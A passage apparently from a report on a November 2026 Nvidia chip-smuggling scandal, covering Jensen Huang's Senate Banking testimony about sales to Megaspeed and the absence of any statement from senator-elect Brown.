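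The same goes for the Nvidia scandal of November 2026. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that federal investigators were examining whether companies had unlawfully rerouted chips, and that the Commerce Department restricted seven Asian firms. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly left the job and returned with President Trump's support. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that on 3 December senators asked Huang about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and his undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had followed the rules, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

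Brown, still a senator-elect, could not question Huang. He could have commented publicly, but there is no known statement from him about the affair.
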